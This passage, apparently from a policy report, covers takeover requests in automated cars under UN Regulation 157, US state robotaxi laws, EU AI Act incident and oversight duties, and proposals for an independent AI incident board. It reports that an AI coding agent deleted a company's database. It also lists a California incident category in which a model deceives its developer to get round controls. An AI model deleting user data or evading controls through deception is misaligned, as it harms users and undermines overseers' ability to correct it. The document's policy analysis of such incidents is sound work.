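The guidelines would fill a gap. The department has published four versions of its automated vehicle policy since 2016, but they cover only Levels 3 to 5, and most cars people can buy are at Level 2. In countries that follow UN vehicle rules, a separate regulation sets minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance systems (text published by EUR-Lex).

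The Board's minimum list of data for the recorder includes whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver got, and any faults. This would show whether and when a car requested a takeover, but not where the driver was looking or what the sensors had detected, two questions that took up much of the BlueCruise investigation.

According to ArcaMax, Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and stressed that the Board had found no equipment failures. ArcaMax also reported that newer versions of BlueCruise already require emergency braking to be on. CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* reported that NHTSA said it would review the requests. The Board's list, last updated a week after the letters went out, showed no formal replies. Unlike Ford, the department is legally required to reply.

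The requests to Ford apply only to new vehicles, but BlueCruise is already in 2.5 million vehicles. NHTSA is investigating some of these for a defect and can seek a recall if it finds one. The investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*.

### A handover written into law

UN Regulation 157 is the most detailed legal answer to the handover problem at Level 3. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States is not one of them. The regulation covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which drive a car on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation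 No. 157* (2023), allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver never responds, the sequence at 130 km/h looks like this:

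| Time since the demand | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal and add sound, vibration or both | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and include a physical signal such as vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a safe stop with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Reach a standstill | 524 m |

The distances are for a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in a safe stop. A gentler stop would take longer. The car would therefore have to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before a planned exit.

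The ten seconds are the minimum wait before the safe stop, and the hazard may be closer than that. A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects a barrier 200 metres ahead would reach it in under six seconds. But the system has to keep driving during the handover, and it must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It could stop in about 130 metres by braking at 5 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the regulation does not count as an emergency. A slow response from the driver should not cause a crash by itself, because the car must still brake.

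The exception is a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit or the power supply. The car may then begin the safe stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it may no longer meet all the requirements, so it must only "aim at" a safe transition to the driver. The legal protection is therefore weakest in the kind of emergency that the crew of Air France 447 faced, in which a single fault both ends the automation and makes taking over harder.

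### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum, judging by the experiments. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and less than 1% of drivers who had been reading would have made no input after ten seconds, according to the curve fitted earlier. Recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers can also take over during the safe stop, which gives them about nine more seconds at 130 km/h. A few would still not take over in time, as one driver in a non-urgent experiment needed 25.7 seconds.

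Drivers who are slowest to respond matter less when the car can stop safely on its own. In the worked example with invented figures, a ten-second handover followed by a safe stop had the lowest expected loss of all the options, and Regulation 157 requires essentially that arrangement. It is much less clear that drivers will steer well once they respond, and the regulation addresses this only partly. After a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel gets control only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for instance because their eyes are mainly on the road. But in Volvo's track experiment, drivers who were looking at the road still hit the obstacle. They had received no takeover request, though, so a driver responding to one should do better.

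The regulation also requires the car's screens to stop showing films or games when a takeover demand begins. This is a sensible way to recover the driver's attention, but it does not affect a handheld phone, which is likely to slow a takeover more than the car's screens would.

### Checking that somebody can respond

A handover can work only if somebody is able to take over. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement. If these have not confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds, the car warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it must issue the demand.

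A driver who fell asleep could therefore go up to 45 seconds without a transition demand. Because the system is driving, this delay matters only if something else goes wrong in the meantime, whereas at Level 2 it would be very dangerous. The two-sign requirement is also much stricter than the steering-wheel check in Williston.

Several other clauses would prevent failures that investigators have found elsewhere. After a safe stop, the system turns itself off, and the driver must restart the car before turning it on again, so it cannot keep re-engaging as MCAS did. When the driver takes over, the car must not switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, because that could leave the driver unsure whether they or the car is in control. The car is also allowed to weaken or ignore a driver's input that is about to cause a collision. That clause would be relevant to a case like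 Katy, although the regulation does not apply to residential streets or to Tesla's Level 2 software.

The regulation also requires a *data storage system for automated driving*, which must show how the system and the driver interacted. The driver cannot switch on the automation unless this recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a trip, the car must immediately hand over control. American drivers can use BlueCruise without such a recorder.

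### From motorways to driverless cars

Regulation 157 covers one feature on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) lists two instruments in the framework. One is a global technical regulation, which China, the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Britain developed together. The other is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the final text tracked by GlobalAutoRegs.

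Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the new rules use a *safety case* instead of one figure that every system must meet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and fit a data recorder, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The monitoring duty could matter most for handovers, since rare failures show up only after many cars have been in use for a long time.

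Sources differ on when the framework takes effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. The dates may belong to different instruments. Regulation 157 was adopted on 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the same interval would bring Regulation 185 into force in January 2027. American support for the global regulation does not change American law, because NHTSA would still have to write its own rule.

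Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is turning the framework into a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. By late June 2026, the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The standard sets safety baselines for each level of automation, adds standard test scenarios, and strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and overreliance. Training should help people recognise a takeover request, but Volvo's experiment suggests it may do little more, since drivers who had been told the system's limits still crashed.

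### State rules for robotaxis

Driverless fleets in the United States depend mainly on state permission, and states can act faster than federal rule-makers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the San Francisco collision. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road but set no design rules for other companies.

California has since added ongoing obligations through Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. Starting in July 2026, the law lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. It also requires a dedicated phone line for emergency services. When officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

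The two-minute limit is demanding, given that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case during San Francisco's power cut. But companies only have to send the instruction within that time, and a car waiting in a queue for remote advice may be unable to follow it. A limit on how long a car may block a lane would address the harm more directly and let companies choose between hiring more remote agents, improving their software and running smaller fleets.

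Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The requirement took effect in May 2026. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automation fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for handling them. The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Cruise's pull-over and the cars stranded in San Francisco showed that how well such a requirement protects the public depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition, and a company's own statement is weak evidence that its vehicles can reach one.

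### Whether to act on a single accident

Regulators who act after one crash may be reacting to a freak event, and their rule can add costs to every car to prevent something that would never have happened again. The rule can also tie carmakers to today's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* points out that US vehicle standards, designed mainly around human drivers, may limit the development of automated vehicles. People with these concerns would rather wait for crash statistics.

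Statistics on fatal crashes take a long time to become precise. Ford reported more than 500 million highway miles with BlueCruise, according to CBT News, and NHTSA's investigation file lists two fatal crashes. If those were the only fatal crashes in that distance, the best estimate of the rate would be 0.4 per 100 million miles. But with only two events, the 95% range runs from about 0.05 to 1.4, about a 30-fold difference. Analysts would need roughly 100 fatal crashes to estimate the rate to within about 20%, and at the same rate, that many would take 25 billion miles to occur.

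A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the accident revealed a general problem, *B* the yearly benefit of a rule if it did, and *T* the number of years until good statistics arrive. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the rule if the accident was a fluke, and *L* the number of years a mistaken rule would stay in force. Acting now is better when

$$q \times B \times T > (1-q) \times C \times L$$

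Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is general, and collecting the statistics to find out would take five years. If a mistaken rule would last ten years, the rule's yearly benefit must be at least twice its yearly cost to justify acting now. If the regulator would repeal a mistaken rule within a year, the benefit need only be a fifth of the cost. An expiry date or a compulsory review therefore makes it much easier to justify acting early.

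The value of *q* depends on what investigators learned, and one crash can be enough to make it high. Investigating a single crash can reveal a design feature that every car of the same model shares, even though one crash is weak evidence of how often something happens. BlueCruise's timer restarted after a 0.2-second glance in every Mach-E with that software, whether or not its driver ever crashed. The FAA had similarly strong evidence about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, and it was wrong to let the aircraft keep flying until the second crash, because investigators already knew how the software could fail.

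The concern that rules will freeze designs is more justified when it is about how regulators write a rule. If NHTSA had responded to the Williston crash by requiring a certain force on the steering wheel, carmakers might have had to keep a poor sensor after cameras became available. The Board instead asked for a better way to sense engagement, which left the method open. In 2026 it made a more specific request, that cars distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. The Board based this largely on one crash and a test with one man in a parked car. These are weak evidence of how many drivers do this but good evidence that the camera cannot detect it, and the request still lets engineers choose a solution.

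A rule drawn from one accident can also be wrong for the next. A ban on driverless cars moving after a crash would have protected the pedestrian in Cruise's San Francisco collision, but it could leave another car stopped in a fast lane with passengers inside. Regulation 157 can forbid a car to move off after a safe stop because a driver can move it. A driverless car needs a test of whether moving is safe, which is harder to write and verify than a ban.

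Data recording is the easiest case because a recorder costs little and does not restrict how engineers design the automation. It also shortens *T* by producing the evidence that people who prefer to wait say they need. The Board asked for a rule requiring recorders in 2017, after a single fatal crash. Nine years later, American regulators have not adopted one and lack the statistics that recorders would provide.

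It is less clear whether following the Board's recommendation would have prevented the school bus violations. The Board had asked NHTSA in 2020 to check how well companies testing driverless cars had planned for school buses, and it was still rating NHTSA's response unacceptable when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in Austin. A review on paper might not have caught a fault introduced by a software update in August 2025, but it could have led NHTSA to ask Waymo to test each new release against a stopped school bus. That requirement would have been inexpensive and would not have depended on how the software worked.

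## Who should investigate harm from AI, and with what powers

Regulators can learn from an accident only if somebody has found out what caused it. A federal board spent two years finding out why two Fords hit stationary cars in 2024. But when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the public had to rely mostly on accounts from companies with a stake in the explanation, and no outside investigator was responsible for checking those accounts.

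### Four possible investigators

The developer, a regulator, an independent board and a court can all investigate the same failure, but they have different strengths. The table is based mainly on US practice.

| | Independence | Access to evidence | Expertise | Speed | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete for its own records | Best on its own system | Days or weeks | Can change its own product |
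| Sector regulator | Good, unless its own decisions contributed | Can demand records | Good within its sector | Months or years | Can write rules and seek recalls |
| Independent board | Best | Can subpoena witnesses and design data | Own staff, plus company engineers | One to two years | Can only recommend |
| Court | Neutral judge, but each side picks its experts | Each side can demand documents | Mostly hired witnesses | Often many years | Damages and precedents |

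Developers are the quickest to respond. Railway announced a way to undo deletions a week after PocketOS lost its data. But a developer has an interest in the outcome, and Cruise's incomplete briefings showed how much officials can miss when they rely on a company's account. Hiring an outside firm helps only partly, because the company still chooses and pays the firm.

A regulator can act on its own findings, but it may be reluctant to examine its own mistakes. The FAA's guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond quickly to a failure. The NTSB had no part in certifying the 737 MAX, so it could criticise that guidance freely.

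Courts can bring out evidence that a company has missed or withheld. In the lawsuit over the 2019 Key Largo crash, Tesla said it did not have important crash data, but an expert working for the victims then recovered the data from the car's computer. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and many cases settle first.

All four kinds of investigator may examine an airliner crash, but when a chatbot or coding agent fails in the United States, often only the developer investigates, along with a court if somebody sues.

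### What the law requires in late 2026

Several new laws require companies to report incidents, but few require anyone to investigate.

| Law | What it covers | Deadline for a report | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with "high-risk" systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company must |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No separate duty |
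| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models, the most powerful ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours | No duty |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Incidents with authorised self-driving vehicles | Left to regulations | Government inspectors can |

Article 73 requires the company that provides the AI system to investigate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text, the company must do this without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is useful for software, where a quick fix can destroy the evidence, but the company doesn't have to wait for permission. The national authority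 must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, though it does not have to run its own inquiry.

For now, the duty has little practical effect. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the summer of 2026 the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73, and only a few countries had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

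Even in 2028, Article 73 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. For medical devices, it will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries. Most accidents that investigators have studied in detail would therefore not lead to an Article 73 report.

Chatbots are more likely to come under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A death counts as a serious incident if the system led to it "directly or indirectly", so a suicide in which a chatbot played a part could qualify.

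In July 2026, the AI Office also gained the power to enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. They would not cover Cursor's agent running on Anthropic's Claude, which deleted PocketOS's data, because Cursor and Anthropic are separate companies.

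The AI Office, however, is a regulator, and it uses these powers to find out whether a company broke the law. It must publish its decisions, but a decision about compliance need not explain what caused the harm. If an agent causes damage without any breach of the Act, there may be no public explanation.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of critical safety incident:

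- somebody steals or tampers with a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The last of these is a near miss, which the EU's definition leaves out. But the California list would not cover PocketOS's loss, and it probably would not cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. Under both laws, officials will learn that something serious has happened, but not necessarily why.

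The UK's Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to creating an accident board. It provides for inspectors who can enter premises, require evidence and publish findings. Their purpose would be to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. They would be less independent than the NTSB, because the transport minister who appoints them is also responsible for authorising the vehicles. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

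### The EU's duty of human oversight

The AI Act also covers whether a person can step in. Its rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This is a design rule, so it does not require a report or an investigation. It applies from the same 2027 and 2028 dates as the other high-risk rules. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

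Article 14 sets no minimum time for an overseer to respond, unlike UN Regulation 157, which sets ten seconds. This is understandable in a law that covers both hiring software and power grids, but it leaves developers to decide how much time an overseer needs. Article 14 itself also doesn't require a test with realistic users. Such a test could have shown Boeing that its assumptions about pilots were wrong.

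The AI Act also requires developers to help overseers "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine this clause and criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for overreliance between the companies that develop AI and those that use it. Awareness also may not help much, as Volvo's track test suggested. It would be better to show, before a system goes on sale, that its overseers catch most of its serious errors.

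Chiodo and colleagues object that Article 14 treats human involvement too simply, because a person who can only stop a program has much less influence than one who works through a decision with it. The criticism is fair, but after a failed handover an investigator can still use the article's list to ask whether the overseer could understand the output and had a working way to stop the system.

### The argument for an independent AI board

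The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published the best-known proposal for a board. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend that an independent agency investigate significant AI incidents and suggest safety rules. Their argument has five main premises:

1. AI systems already cause serious harm.
2. Separate reporting schemes for each sector give an incomplete picture.
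3. Reports alone do not establish causes.
4. Investigations lead to safer designs and better rules.
5. The investigator should be independent.

Dixon and Frase cite the AI Incident Database, which held 547 incidents by September 2023, to show that harm is growing. Counts based on news reports are a poor measure of growth, but the deaths and injuries already on record are enough to justify an investigator whether or not harm is growing.

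Dixon and Frase's evidence against separate reporting schemes comes from American hospitals. States adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to combine their figures and find national trends. They therefore want one set of minimum requirements for all sectors, with compulsory reports from companies and voluntary ones from everyone else. This is a good argument for common reporting forms, but a country could have those without a board.

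The strongest premise is that reports do not establish causes. Sidhu and colleagues agree that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk. Ford's reports to NHTSA would not have revealed that its monitoring software could mistake a phone for the road, which investigators discovered only by testing the software.

There is good evidence that investigations improve safety in aviation. The evidence is more mixed for cars, as the long wait for automation data in crash recorders shows. A board that can only make recommendations needs a regulator willing to act on them, and the United States has no such regulator for most chatbots and agents.

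Dixon and Frase offer weaker support for independence. They credit investigations by both the NTSB and NHTSA with saving lives, but NHTSA is a regulator, so their examples support investigation in general rather than independent investigation. The better argument for independence is that regulators sometimes contribute to accidents, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

They also want companies to design AI systems so that outsiders can investigate them, with something like a flight recorder that saves the state of a model during an incident. They left the definition of a "significant" incident to later work. In a 2025 follow-up, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, they proposed compulsory reporting of all incidents, however minor, and of near misses. A board would have to ignore nearly all of those reports. That is normal for an accident board, but it makes the choice of cases important, and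 a company should not be able to influence it.

The R Street Institute's *The NTSB as a model for cybersecurity* applies the same model to computer break-ins and suggests considering a "wholly independent board" to determine their probable cause. The United States later tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. It examined several major hacking cases, but it could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The government dismissed all its members in January 2025. An AI board would need subpoena powers and a basis in law that makes it harder to dissolve.

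### Objections to a board

An AI board should take the cases that nobody else has the job of investigating, above all failures of chatbots and agents. It should leave cars to the NTSB and medical devices to the FDA, and lend them people who understand machine learning. AI is used in so many industries that a board covering all of them might lack the expertise to investigate any of them well. A crash investigator, for example, knows little about hiring software. The NTSB does cover aircraft, ships, railways and pipelines, with specialists for each, but all of those can crash, spill or burn, so the methods overlap more than they would for a car and a credit-scoring program.

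**Many harms are diffuse.** If a hiring program rejects slightly too many older applicants, there is no single event to investigate and perhaps no single victim who can prove harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that such harms may look insignificant one at a time but become severe in total. A board could study samples of decisions, but this would be closer to an audit than an accident investigation, and regulators who can demand data from many companies seem better placed to do it. The objection is right about these cases, but a board could still investigate a deleted database or a death, because each has a specific time, a victim and a log.

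**AI developers know their models best** and can pay experts far more than a government board can. Aviation boards have the same problem, and the BEA dealt with it by checking Airbus's flight tests against data from the flight recorders. An AI board could supervise a developer replaying an incident, then vary the inputs itself. But Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that even the people who built a deep-learning system are often unclear about why it failed.

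**Existing agencies could investigate harm from AI.** In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not enforce rules. They estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies might talk to NIST more openly than to a regulator, and the hub could follow up credible reports of threats. This would be quicker and cheaper than setting up a new agency. But voluntary schemes miss the companies with the most to hide, and Dixon and Frase found that such schemes missed incidents in health care. The best compromise may be a small investigation unit inside an existing agency, with subpoena powers and legal protection from interference. The host agency should not regulate the products that the unit investigates.

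A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, which had earlier published the proposal by Croxton and colleagues, recommends a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to AI companies, so that the companies cannot pick their own. A clearinghouse could also assign investigators to incidents too small for a board. If an outside body had chosen the law firm that examined Cruise, the firm's conclusion about the company's intentions would have been easier to trust.

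### Candour and redress

People are more willing to admit mistakes if nobody can use the admission against them. NASA runs the FAA's confidential reporting system because it has no power to punish the pilots who write in. International rules likewise keep aircraft accident inquiries separate from proceedings to assign blame. But a family that has lost someone needs to know who was responsible, and confidential testimony may be the best evidence.

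American transport law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's report out of lawsuits but leaves the underlying facts available. A similar rule for AI would give both the investigating board and the court the logs, the model version and the system prompt. Only what engineers told investigators about their own decisions would stay out of lawsuits. Victims would lose some useful evidence, but without this protection engineers might not talk to investigators, and much of that evidence would not exist.

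The compromise depends on the logs surviving. A family may take months to find a lawyer, and by then the developer may have deleted the logs under its normal policy. The EU's AI Office can order a company to keep data, but only once it knows there is a reason to. A better rule would require the company to preserve evidence as soon as it learns of a serious incident, without waiting for an order.

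Current reporting laws give companies less reason to be candid. Under the EU's template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that alone doesn't stop an opposing lawyer from using its contents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025) lists both early warning and accountability among the aims of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence will probably have lawyers write it.

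Victims can be compensated before anyone decides who was to blame. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to prove that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the payment from the manufacturer, and it has the funds and the motive to find out what went wrong. This works because car insurance is compulsory, unlike insurance for chatbots or coding agents.

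### When a company is negligent

Without such a scheme, victims often have to prove *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Htin uses a well-known test from American law, the Learned Hand formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a carmaker could detect handheld phones for $20 a car, and this would prevent a $5 million crash in one car out of 100,000. The expected saving is $50 a car, so leaving the feature out is negligent. If it would prevent such a crash in only one car out of 500,000, the expected saving is $10 a car, and leaving it out is reasonable. The answer depends on this probability, *P*, which companies may not know and victims are even less able to estimate. Regulators could help both sides by collecting data on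 mileage and the number of failed handovers.

The formula also helps to decide whose precautions to examine. If a hospital buys a program to find patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, Htin argues, the burden on a doctor of checking its answer is effectively infinite, so it makes little sense to call that doctor negligent. The developer could more easily make the program flag unfamiliar cases, and the hospital could train its staff on examples of the program's mistakes.

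Htin prefers negligence to *strict liability*, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Htin worries that strict liability would make developers pay for risks nobody could foresee and discourage open-source work. These are real drawbacks, but negligence leaves the victim of an unforeseeable failure without compensation, even though the developer is usually better able to insure against it.

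The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps strict liability for products and extends it to software. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If an AI system is too complex for a victim to explain how it caused the harm, the court must presume the link, provided the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's account of the rule leaves out this last condition. The presumption would help someone who has only a fragment of a chat log make a claim against a company that has the full log.

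### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame and protects the machine and the company behind it. This is usually the person nearest the failure, who had the least influence over how the system worked. Blaming them is unfair and dangerous, because a company that escapes blame has less reason to fix the system. The Post Office's treatment of its sub-postmasters is the clearest example.

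Htin applies Elish's idea to Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe. Uber's software had delayed braking for one second, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, which reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator therefore took all the criminal blame, which fits Elish's idea, although the operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Uber also removed the braking delay, which does not fit the idea because the faulty design was not preserved.

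The 2025 Florida verdict against Tesla over the Key Largo crash fits less well. The driver was reaching for his phone with a foot on the accelerator, and Tesla blamed him alone. The jury gave him 67% of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million and a driver's share of about $86 million. But the $200 million in punitive damages was for Tesla alone, so the company owes nearly three times the driver's nominal share. The driver had already settled with the victims separately.

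The jury therefore held the driver mainly responsible and Tesla partly responsible. Tesla has appealed. That division would stand if the court only cut the punitive damages. If the court instead found Tesla not liable, the driver would bear all the blame, and the case would become a much better example of the crumple zone.

By contrast, the French appeals court that convicted Airbus and Air France over flight 447 put all the blame on the companies. The pilots had died, so the court could not have convicted them, but these cases still suggest that courts do not always blame the human closest to the accident. The risk that they will seems greatest when prosecutors charge an individual and nobody with money and expert witnesses challenges the company's account. Three cases are too few to show how often that happens.

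Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised car that is driving itself cannot be guilty of an offence that results from how the car drives, such as dangerous driving. If the car asks the person to take over, this protection lasts until the set period for doing so ends. That period must be long enough for the person to get ready and take control, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who never responds. The person still has other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts.

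Under this rule, a driver who takes eight seconds to respond when the law allows ten has done nothing wrong, even if the car crashes in the sixth second. Investigators would then have to look for the cause in the car or in the rules under which it was approved. The rule does not protect drivers using partial automation, because British law treats the person supervising such a system as the driver throughout. Most of the crashes that investigators have examined involved systems of this kind.
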